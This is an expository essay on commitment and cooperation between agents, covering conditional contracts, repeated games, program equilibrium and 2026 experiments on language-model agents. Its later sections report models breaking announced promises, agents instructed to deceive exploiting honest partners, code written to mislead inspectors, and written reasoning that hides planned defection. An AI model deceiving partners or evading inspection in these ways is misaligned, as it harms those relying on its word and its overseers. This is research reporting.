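A conditional commitment deals with the last mover more directly. In the repair-records deal, the contract could read, "I will share if you sign this too; otherwise I will withhold." The server carries out the actions only after signing has closed. An agent that doesn't sign remains free to share or withhold.

| | B signs | B shares without signing | B withholds without signing |
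|---|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A shares without signing | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds without signing | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In every column, signing gives A at least as much as either alternative, and strictly more if B signs. The same holds for B. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can hire one and settle. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) likewise proves that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma when commitments bind only if everyone commits.

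Signing is safe whether the agents sign simultaneously or in turn, because a signature commits an agent to share only if the other signs too. With sealed signatures, an agent that signs alone withholds, so it can't be exploited. If A signs first and B sees it, B earns 3 by signing, 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing without a signature, so B signs. Going last no longer helps B, because A withholds if B refuses to sign.

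Taking turns even has a slight advantage. With sealed signatures, if A expects B not to sign and to withhold, A earns 1 whether it signs or not. Both agents could therefore fail to sign just because each expects the other not to. If A signs first in public, it can expect B to follow.

The condition also solves the investment problem in which firm 2 could not believe firm 1's claim of low costs. Suppose the firms agree to invest only if both sign. Firm 1 will sign if its costs are low, because it would gain from the deal, and refuse if they are high, because it would lose money. Firm 2 can therefore sign without knowing firm 1's costs, since it will have to invest only if they are low. For harder cases, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds a device that lets agents reveal private information under agreed conditions.

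Commitments that depend on the other agent's action may not settle what happens. If both agents bind themselves to match each other, both sharing and both withholding would satisfy the two contracts, and if one binds itself to match while the other binds itself to do the opposite, no pair of actions would satisfy both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on which commitment the other side has chosen, rather than on the resulting action. They build on a model by Moshe Tennenholtz in which two players submit computer programs that read each other before choosing. This arrangement would suit software agents.

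The server doesn't need to be able to block a forbidden action. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers players who each promise not to take a particular action if the other makes the matching promise. Anyone who can see the promises and the actions can check afterwards whether a player kept its word. In the repair-records deal, a fine of more than 2 would be enough to deter an agent from breaking its promise if the fine were certain to be imposed, since the most an agent can gain by breaking it is 2.

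### Which deal the agents sign

Conditional commitments can support many deals besides equal sharing. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a two-player game, a rich enough set of these commitments can produce in equilibrium any possible average payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. In the repair-records deal, each firm can secure only 1 alone, so the firms have a wide range of outcomes to bargain over.

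Order matters again when the agents choose which contract to sign. Suppose A moves first and irrevocably signs a contract that leaves the outcome to a lottery. With probability 0.6, A withholds and B shares, and with probability 0.4 both share. A would average 4.2 and B 1.2. If B can only take the contract or leave it, B signs, because refusing would give it only 1. A has then won a commitment race. If the agents instead sign without seeing each other's choice and pick different contracts, no deal takes effect and each firm gets 1. The agents can still deadlock, but neither can trick the other into sharing alone.

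Cheap talk is useful for avoiding that outcome. Kalai and colleagues point out that two parties choosing from a large stock of contracts are unlikely to pick the same one without communicating, but fairly likely to if they can talk. An agent also has good reason to believe its partner's promise to sign. A partner that plans to withhold earns 1 whether or not the agent signs, so it gains nothing by lying, and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. In Clark, Kay and Sefton's experiment, students mostly kept their agreements when a defector had nothing to gain from being trusted, even though, unlike an agent that signs alone, a player who cooperated alone got nothing.

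In Snowdrift, simultaneous signing prevents a player from using a visible refusal to push the other into shovelling alone. Suppose the contract reads, "I will shovel if you sign this too; otherwise I will stay in the car." If A signs, B gets 3 by signing, 1 by shovelling without signing and 0 by staying in the car, so joint signing is an equilibrium. But if B moves first and A can see its choice, B can refuse to sign and stay in the car. A then gets 1 by shovelling without signing and 0 by signing, so A does better to shovel, and B gets 5 instead of the 3 it would get from joint signing.

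Simultaneous moves can also settle who gets the better side of a deal. Kalai and colleagues describe two players competing for something only one can have, such as custody of a child. The winner gets 3 and the loser 2, but both get 0 if they fail to agree. Each player submits a sealed number, 1 or 2, along with a contract under which player 1 wins if the numbers match and player 2 wins if they differ. Either player can guarantee itself an average of 2.5 by choosing its number at random. If player 2 could see player 1's number before choosing, it would win every time.

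The players can submit their numbers at different times. Player 1 can openly send a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes, and the number of factors is its hidden choice. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, player 2 can't work out how many factors there are, but player 1 can prove it later by revealing them. Player 2 therefore gains nothing by choosing its own number after receiving player 1's message.

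## The case that observation and punishment matter more than order

On this view, the order of moves matters only because it affects what the agents can see and how soon they can punish a breach. A second mover that sees a broken promise can respond at once. Agents that will meet again can also respond in the next round, even if they move simultaneously.

### Repeating the deal

Suppose the two maintenance agents face the repair-records deal every month, and each learns at the end of the month what the other did. Each promises to share until one of them withholds, and then to withhold for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let *δ* be the weight an agent puts on next month's payoff relative to this month's. It reflects the agent's patience and the chance that the deal continues.

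With sealed orders, an agent that keeps its promise earns R every month. One that breaks it earns T this month and P in every later month. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The threat to withhold for good is credible, because an agent that expects its partner to withhold would only lose by sharing.

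Now let A move first each month, with B seeing A's move before choosing. If A withholds, B withholds in the same month, so A earns 1 instead of 5. A then earns 1 in every later month, compared with 3 a month for keeping its promise. A therefore always does worse by breaking it, even if A gives no weight to future months. Once A has shared, B still faces the same choice as it did with sealed orders, because it can take 5 now and earn 1 in every month after that.

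| Order of moves | Weight A must put on next month | Weight B must put on next month |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | At least 1/2 | At least 1/2 |
| A first, B second | Any | At least 1/2 |

When the agents take turns, therefore, only B, who moves second, has to be trusted. If both agents have a *δ* of 0.9, the deal holds in either order, and if both have 0.4, it fails in either order. Order can matter when their values differ. If A's *δ* is 0.2 and B's is 0.9, the deal holds only if A moves first. A firm that serves one-time customers is in B's position. Each customer can safely go first, as long as later customers can see how the firm treated earlier ones.

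The threshold depends heavily on how quickly the partner discovers a breach. Suppose an agent can upload forged records, and its partner needs *n* months to discover the forgery. The forger collects 5 in each of those months, so the promise holds only if *δⁿ* is at least 1/2. This means *δ* must be at least 0.89 for a six-month delay and 0.94 for a year-long one. Taking turns no longer protects B from A, because B can't tell a forged upload from a genuine one when it replies.

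Permanent withholding also hurts the punisher, whose payoff falls from 3 to 1, and one mistaken report can end cooperation for good. The agents could instead withhold for a few months and then start again, but this milder threat works only if they are more patient. Three months of punishment are enough if *δ* is at least 0.54, and two months if it is at least 0.62. A single month isn't enough for any *δ* below 1. An agent that can return under a new name can escape any of these punishments.

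### When the last round is known

If both agents know that the deal ends after twelve months, they have no later month in which to punish a breach in the twelfth. Both therefore withhold in that month, whether they move simultaneously or in turn. Since they will withhold in month twelve anyway, the threat of doing so can't protect their promises in month eleven. The same reasoning, which game theorists call unravelling, applies to each earlier month back to the first, as in the exchange of ten repair records.

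A known end date makes cooperation unravel only if the agents can't cooperate in the last round. In a Stag Hunt they can, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single encounter.

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about the other agent can also postpone the breakdown. Suppose two months remain, A moves first in each, and both agents weight the months equally. B has promised to match A's moves. With probability *p*, B is a program that always does so. Otherwise, B is an opportunist that cares only about its own payoff.

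In the last month, A earns 3*p* on average by sharing and 1 by withholding, so it shares if *p* is above 1/3. In the month before, if B is an opportunist and has seen A share, it could withhold and earn 5. A would then know that B is an opportunist and withhold in the last month, so B would earn only 1 more, for a total of 6. If B shares instead, it earns 3, A learns nothing about it, and B can earn 5 by withholding in the last month, for a total of 8. An opportunist therefore keeps its promise until the last month.

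The probability *p* needed for A to start by sharing falls by a factor of three with each extra month remaining, to 1 in 243 with five months left. But when *p* is that low, the opportunist may break its promise before the last month. A record of kept promises is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has no future dealings to protect.

### When the first move is hard to see

Taking turns helps only if the second mover can see what the first mover did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of misreading the first move can remove the advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example by computer. The choices in the example can stand for how much two firms produce, and A's payoff is listed first.

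| | B produces little | B produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| A produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| A produces a moderate amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns less by producing a lot than by producing a moderate amount. So if the firms choose simultaneously, both produce a moderate amount and each earns 4. If A moves first and B sees the move, A can earn 5 by producing a lot, because B's best reply is to produce little.

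Now suppose B sees only a report of A's move, which is right 99% of the time. If B is sure that A will produce a lot, it treats any report of moderate production as an error and still produces little. But A could then earn 6 by switching to moderate production, so B would be wrong to be sure. If B is instead sure that A will produce a moderate amount, it ignores any report of high production, and A's best choice is to produce a moderate amount. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is therefore the one they would reach with sealed orders.

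The same problem affects the Stag Hunt, where taking turns removed the doubt that prevents cooperation. If reports are sometimes wrong, mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again. When B is sure that A will defect, it dismisses a report of cooperation as a mistake, so A has no reason to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, so the agents again have to guess which one to expect.

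In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised choices. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which A produces a lot 99% of the time and a moderate amount 1% of the time. Because A isn't completely predictable, B can't dismiss a report of moderate production, which is equally likely to be true or false. B responds to such a report by producing a moderate amount 51% of the time, so A gains nothing by choosing moderate production more often. A earns 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

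Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the reports are at least 75% accurate. But the game has another randomised equilibrium, in which A rarely produces a lot, so we can't tell from the theory alone what the firms will do.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on students in Berlin. Each condition had 20 first movers and 20 second movers, who played five rounds with a new partner each time. When the reports had a 1% chance of error, the number of first movers who tried to use their advantage rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With a 10% chance of error, it rose from 7 to 14. These results favour van Damme and Hurkens, although the lower number at the start with noisier reports suggests that people had to learn that committing still worked.

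Software that learns by trial and error may not learn this. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) compared several models of learning, and in all but one the players could settle on the no-commitment outcome. In models where a finite group of players adopts strategies that do better and occasionally experiments, that outcome is almost always the long-run result if the group is large enough. With a 1% chance of error, a group of more than 100 players is large enough.

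### Programs that read each other

Even when two AI agents choose their moves simultaneously and in secret, one that has a copy of the other's code may be able to work out the other's choice. If both have each other's code, each can know something about the other's move before making its own, which people who take turns can't do.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in a paper also titled *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. In the repair-records deal, each agent could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, withhold."

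If both submit it, both share and earn 3. If B submits anything else, A's program withholds and B earns at most 1. Neither agent can gain by changing its program, so the pair is an equilibrium of the game in which the agents choose programs. Breaking the promise would now lower B's payoff by 2 instead of raising it by 2, because A's program detects the change before acting. The punishment comes in the same round, and neither agent has to go first. Two programs that always withhold are also an equilibrium, so the agents may still need to talk to settle on the better one.

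Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that exact matching fails after any rewrite of the program, even one that leaves its behaviour unchanged. If the two firms' programmers named a variable differently, two cooperative agents would withhold from each other.

A more robust program bases its move on what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true"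 for some statement S, it can prove S. The programs meet this condition by design, because a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate.

Another approach is for each program to simulate the other. If both always did this, the simulations would never end, because each simulated program would have to simulate its partner in turn. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every earlier one copies it. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with that small probability.

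*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies agents that watch a joint simulation of their situation before acting. The simulated agents have watched a simulation of their own, and so on. An agent that defects in a simulation can face punishment one level up, much as it would in the next round of a repeated game. Games with this kind of simulation are strategically equivalent to repeated games, so simulation can support bad outcomes as well as good ones. The paper predicts that agents would use such simulations only if they all expected to gain.

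In practice, programs have had difficulty interpreting each other's code. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. In Glass's own tournament, the strategies were short documents in plain English. A language model read both players' documents and decided whether one player's document called for splitting a sum with the other or keeping it all. Of nine strategies, the winner shared only with those that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. But the model carried out each document as written, so no player could depart from its stated strategy.

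### When only one agent can look

Often only one side can examine the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do. The simulated player either can't tell whether it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge.

In the paper's main example, Alice decides whether to let a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and she loses her savings. Without simulation, the company would probably defect, so Alice declines.

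Now suppose Alice can simulate the system for $7,000. In one equilibrium, the company has the system defect 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. At that defection rate, blind trust would cost her an average of $7,000 in stolen savings, the same as simulating. The company would earn $25,000 on average whether its system cooperated or defected. Alice ends up $16,250 better off than if she had walked away. The old equilibrium, in which she walks away without simulating, still exists.

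If simulation becomes cheaper, the company's system defects less often. At a price of $1,000, it defects 1% of the time. Alice doesn't check more often, because her rate of checking has to keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the company's payoffs haven't changed.

If simulation uses no resources, the simulated player in effect moves first, regardless of the actual timing. This can work against the simulator. In Snowdrift, the simulated driver gets the first mover's advantage and can leave the shovelling to the simulator, which would be better off without the ability to simulate. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, one-way simulation changes nothing, since the simulator defects whatever it finds. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can improve the outcome for both sides in a broad class of trust games, but they also give examples where it leaves both worse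 off because their cooperation depended on the simulated player's privacy.

Simulation is also less useful if the simulated agent can make a fresh random choice when it acts, a possibility that *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines. Alice could then learn how likely the agent is to defect, but not whether it will. The company could have its system defect just under 20% of the time, and Alice would still do slightly better by trusting it than by walking away. The company would earn almost $50,000 on average and Alice almost nothing, so she would have no reason to pay for the simulation.

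### Swapped code and incomplete inspection

All these arrangements assume that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, name two ways this assumption can fail. The other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, or the agent's owner may change it after the inspection.

Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action its owner wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria in which neither player randomises then produce the same outcomes as if there had been no inspection. If owners in the repair-records deal can swap the code unnoticed in this way, both agents withhold, and showing the code is no better than making a promise that can't be verified.

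Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose it always recognises honest programs and catches a cheating one with probability *a*. A cheat then earns T if it gets through and P if it is caught, so cheating doesn't pay if

$$a \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This is the same threshold as in the repeated game, except that the chance of being caught replaces the weight on the next round. The threshold rises with the temptation to cheat. If an agent could gain 21 instead of 5 by withholding, inspection would have to catch nine cheats in ten.

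Language models can already read simple strategies well enough to pass the lower threshold. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names and comments were hidden, and 84% when all other names in the code were scrambled too. Newer models would probably do better. But these programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs for repeated games, those told to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead.

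The programs in those games also examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, while the models kept adapting to how their opponents had played. Agents that meet repeatedly may therefore learn much of what they need from each other's past play.

An agent that can't see the other program's code at all can still test how that program behaves. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can pass every test and still defect on any input the tests left out. Testing deters cheating only if the program can't tell a test from the real interaction.

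Secure hardware offers a partial defence against swapped code. It runs a program in a sealed part of the processor and gives outsiders cryptographic proof, called remote attestation, of which program is running. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have broken into such hardware by exploiting memory access patterns and the timing of the processor's operations. Attestation also covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so Firm B could run the promised program there and have another system withhold the records.

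## Experiments in which models announce a choice and then act in secret

An agent that can't inspect its partner's code or see its partner's move has only the partner's announcement to go on. Several experiments from 2026 put language models in this position. The models announce their choices simultaneously in some experiments and in turn in others, but they always act without seeing each other's current moves.

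### Announcements written by the experimenters

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six one-round games in groups of three to five.

| Game | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The diners split the bill equally |
| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half and everyone shares it equally; players keep what they don't contribute |
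| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice one's own |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0; the others get 1 if somebody volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, but all get 0 if the total exceeds three fish per player |

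Shi and colleagues gave each model a prompt stating what it and the other players had announced, as if all had spoken at once, and then asked for its action. The model had not written its own announcement, and the other players did not exist. The researchers tested every strategically distinct combination of announcements, asking each model five times per combination and taking its most common answer. On average the models broke 56.6% of the announcements, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference.

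The average is hard to interpret because it includes announcements of selfish actions and depends on how many options a game has. In the Diner's Dilemma, half of the announcements are for the cheap dish, so a model that always orders the expensive dish breaks exactly half of its announcements. GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish, whatever it had announced, and so broke 50%. In Public Goods, contributing nothing always gives a player the highest payoff, and five of the six possible announcements are promises to contribute something. A model that never contributes therefore breaks 83% of its announcements, which was GPT-5's rate.

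GPT-5 also broke 83% of its announcements in Weakest Link, but those breaks harmed nobody. The best reply in that game is to match the lowest effort the others have announced, and only one announcement in six happens to match it. Shi and colleagues separate these cases by asking who gains from each break, assuming that everyone else does what they announced.

| Kind of break | Example | How often models made it when they could |
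|---|---|---|
| Win-win: the breaker gains and the group is no worse off | Backing out of volunteering when somebody else has volunteered | 72.9% |
| Selfish: the breaker gains and the group loses | Promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one | 38.4% |
| Altruistic: the group gains and the breaker does not | Promising the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging: neither gains | Catching more fish than promised and emptying the lake | 19.3% |

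The models were thus about twice as likely to take a harmless gain as one that came at the group's expense. Some of the sabotage may be failed free-riding. When the only player that promised to volunteer backs out, it gets −5 if the others keep their word, but it may have hoped that one of them would volunteer instead.

### Is an assigned announcement a promise?

The prompt in this experiment contained an announcement attributed to the model, followed by an instruction to make a strategic decision to maximise its outcome. No other agent had heard the announcement or relied on it. A person given a statement someone else wrote and told to earn as much as possible might not feel bound by the statement either. The 56.6% is therefore better evidence of how strongly an announcement in the prompt constrains a model's choice than of how often models betray a partner.

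Shi and colleagues give two reasons for assigning the announcements. Every model faces the same situations, which makes the comparison fair, and a model that breaks assigned commitments would probably break its own too. The second reason is weaker, because a model that writes its own announcements also chooses which ones to make. In *When Agents Lie*, where models wrote their own, GPT-5.2 broke 90% of its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and 57% in the first round of Weakest Link. The older GPT-5 had broken 50% and 83% of its assigned announcements in the same games. Both models always ordered the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma, but GPT-5.2 broke more of its announcements because it usually chose to announce the cheap one.

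Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and rate how fully that reasoning acknowledged the break. For most of the tested models, most of the breaks came with little or no acknowledgement. The researchers interpret this as models pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving. The models could also have not regarded the announcements as their own. Because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, the lack of acknowledgement is weak evidence for either explanation.

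### Plans, announcements and actions

The models in *When Agents Lie* had partners that could react. They planned privately, announced their choices in turn and then acted in secret. Shi and colleagues ran the same six games for ten rounds in groups of five, with 20 groups in each condition.

The plan makes it possible to separate breaks that an agent intended when it spoke from changes of mind. A break counts as planned if the announcement already contradicted the plan:

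$$\text{planned share} = \frac{\text{broken announcements that contradicted the plan}}{\text{all broken announcements}}.$$

An agent that announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one has broken its promise. The break is planned if the agent already intended to order the expensive dish when it made the announcement, and unplanned if it intended to order the cheap one. The table shows the break rate for groups whose agents all use the same model, with the planned share in parentheses.

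| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |

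The rates at which models broke their announcements run from 0% for Claude in Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama in the El Farol Bar, and no model is honest or dishonest throughout. Llama's agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, as they had planned. Each earned about 0, though any two of them could have gone and earned 10 apiece. In Weakest Link, Claude kept every announcement and its agents earned 5 a round, the most the game allows. GPT-5.2 kept 85% of its announcements in that game, but its agents earned only 0.62.

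When GPT-5.2 broke its promise in the Volunteer's Dilemma, it had almost never planned to. The agents wrote their plans before hearing any announcements, and an agent that then hears another agent volunteer has a reason to back out. This seems a more likely explanation than deceit, though it can't be confirmed from the plans.

The planned share probably overstates how firmly the models had decided. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Later prompts showed the agent its plan, which may have encouraged it to follow through.

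An agent's written reasoning can also fail to reveal that it plans to break a promise. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* examined 1,261 rounds in which agents that had been told to deceive their opponents promised to cooperate. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations perfectly separated the rounds in which the agent meant to defect from those in which it meant to cooperate. A classifier using the agent's private written reasoning did no better than chance. However, the agents meant to cooperate in only 25 of those rounds.

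### Ten rounds of practice

Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% in the second round and between 12% and 28% in each later one. Claude had stopped announcing the cheap dish but still ordered the expensive one, and its payoff stayed at 2, the amount each diner earns when everybody orders the expensive dish. GPT-5.2, playing only with copies of itself, broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round.

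In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both became more honest. GPT-5.2's break rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. If the average contribution is *c* tokens, the average payoff is 5 + 0.5*c*, because each token costs its owner 1 and returns 1.5 to the group. GPT-5.2's final payoff was 5.03, so it was contributing almost nothing. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means it ended up contributing just over two tokens on average. By the last round, both models' announcements were usually reliable, but only Claude was promising contributions large enough to matter to the group.

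Shi and colleagues report that mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 learned to announce the expensive dish truthfully by the fourth round, but this can't be true of every mixed group. When one Claude agent spoke first among four GPT-5.2 agents, Claude broke 44% of its announcements and the GPT-5.2 agents broke 66%. If the breaks had stopped after three of the ten rounds, neither rate could exceed 30%. When one GPT-5.2 agent spoke first among four Claude agents, the rates were 21% and 10%, which fit the reported finding much better.

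Experience can also make announcements less reliable. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's break rate rose from 10% in the first round to 33% in the last. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to let others volunteer.

### Speaking first and speaking last

In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, no Claude or Llama agent volunteered in any group, and every agent got −5. About 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents had announced that they would volunteer. Taking turns to speak ought to help when agents need to do different things, since one agent could offer to volunteer and the other four could decline. But an agent that has heard others offer can earn more by not volunteering itself, and if every agent secretly acts on that reasoning, nobody volunteers.

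Shi and colleagues tested the effect of speaking order by placing one agent among four running another model and having it announce its choice either first or last. In the Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent among GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round when it spoke first and 0.23 when it spoke last. Ordering the expensive dish would have guaranteed it at least 2 in either position.

The average payoffs show roughly what the agents ordered. Starting from the 2 that each diner earns when everyone orders the expensive dish, a diner that switches to the cheap one loses 3.8 and gives each of the others 1.2. If the Llama agent orders cheap in a share *x* of rounds and each GPT-5.2 agent does so in a share *y*, their average payoffs are

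$$u_{\text{Llama}} = 2 - 3.8x + 4.8y, \qquad u_{\text{GPT}} = 2 + 1.2x - 0.2y.$$

The GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.37 when Llama spoke first and 2.68 when it spoke last. Solving the equations gives the rate at which the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish, which was *x* = 0.31 when it spoke first and *x* = 0.58 when it spoke last. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered it in less than a tenth of rounds in both conditions.

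Every agent had heard all the announcements by the time Llama ordered, so speaking last gave it no extra information at that point. Speaking last changed only what Llama had heard before making its own announcement, and what the others had heard before making theirs. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments, so hearing more of them misleads it further. Llama's orders support this, matching the GPT-5.2 agents' announcements 52% of the time when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last.

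This explanation does not easily account for the groups made up only of Llama agents, which announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one. An agent that believed those announcements would have ordered the expensive dish too. Llama may be inclined to order the cheap dish until others take advantage of it. Either way, hearing four promises before it spoke did not protect it.

The effect of position also depends on the model. A lone GPT-5.2 agent among four Llama agents earned 4.15 speaking first and 6.31 speaking last. By the same calculation, it ordered the cheap dish in about two-thirds of rounds when it spoke first and almost never when it spoke last. A lone Claude agent among Llama agents earned slightly less speaking last (5.54) than speaking first (5.99). In Public Goods, the lone Llama agent among GPT-5.2 agents earned almost the same in both positions, 4.87 and 4.90.

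Each of these averages comes from only 20 groups, and changing the mix of models can matter more than changing the order. When two Llama agents spoke second and fourth in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53, so Llama evidently does not always lose when it plays with GPT-5.2.

### Messages revealed together

Lorè and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. They ran 19,200 ten-round games, each between two copies of the same model. In half the games, the players sent each other messages, and a program revealed both messages at once. The players didn't know how many rounds there would be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised the share of cooperative choices from 59% to 82% and the average payoff from 2.34 to 2.74.

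Messages raised cooperation much more in some models than in others, from 44% to 91% in Qwen 2.5 but only from 70% to 80% in Falcon 3. Without messages, Qwen had mostly alternated between cooperating and defecting, whatever the game. The study's main measure was how often players changed their action from one round to the next, and messages cut this from 63.8% to 18.9% across all models and games. Part of the rise in cooperation may therefore come from messages breaking a mechanical pattern of alternating, rather than from players trusting one another's promises.

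To test whether message content mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text about the sky being blue and grass being green lowered it by 7.4 points, but the same text raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt presented it as the partner's message. For Falcon, the unrelated text had about the same effect as the real message. Content and apparent source both mattered to Qwen, but a model can also switch less often just because its prompt contains more text.

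The effect of a message on Gemma 2 also appeared to depend on its partner's last action. A message about mutual benefit made Gemma's choices steadier than a selfish one did when the partner had just cooperated, but the reverse was true when the partner had just defected.

### Games with and without messages

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* describes a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma between pairs of agents running the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. The agents chose simultaneously, and the program reversed one choice in ten at random, so a defection might be accidental. Each agent wrote its message after choosing, and its opponent read the message before choosing again.

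The researchers gave each agent a hidden persona. Neutral agents sought the highest payoff, benevolent agents avoided deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents had instructions to mislead their opponents. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. The last figure shows that the model can follow an instruction to deceive, but it doesn't measure how often the model would choose to deceive without one.

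Messages helped honest agents recover from accidents. After both players defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. An agent that had defected by accident could say so, and its partner could treat the defection as a mistake instead of retaliating. The effect on benevolent agents was small. They chose to cooperate 28% of the time without messages and 33% with them.

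In a four-player game, messages helped the deceiver instead. Each player could harvest apples for itself or clean up the pollution that would otherwise destroy the crop. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's payoff fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent often harvested after promising to clean, and the others kept cleaning. An agent can punish a liar in the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting against it, but an agent that stops cleaning in this game also hurts everyone else.

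### One conversation or many

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested how often players need to talk. They had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Some people couldn't talk to the model, some chatted with it only before the first round, and others chatted before every round.

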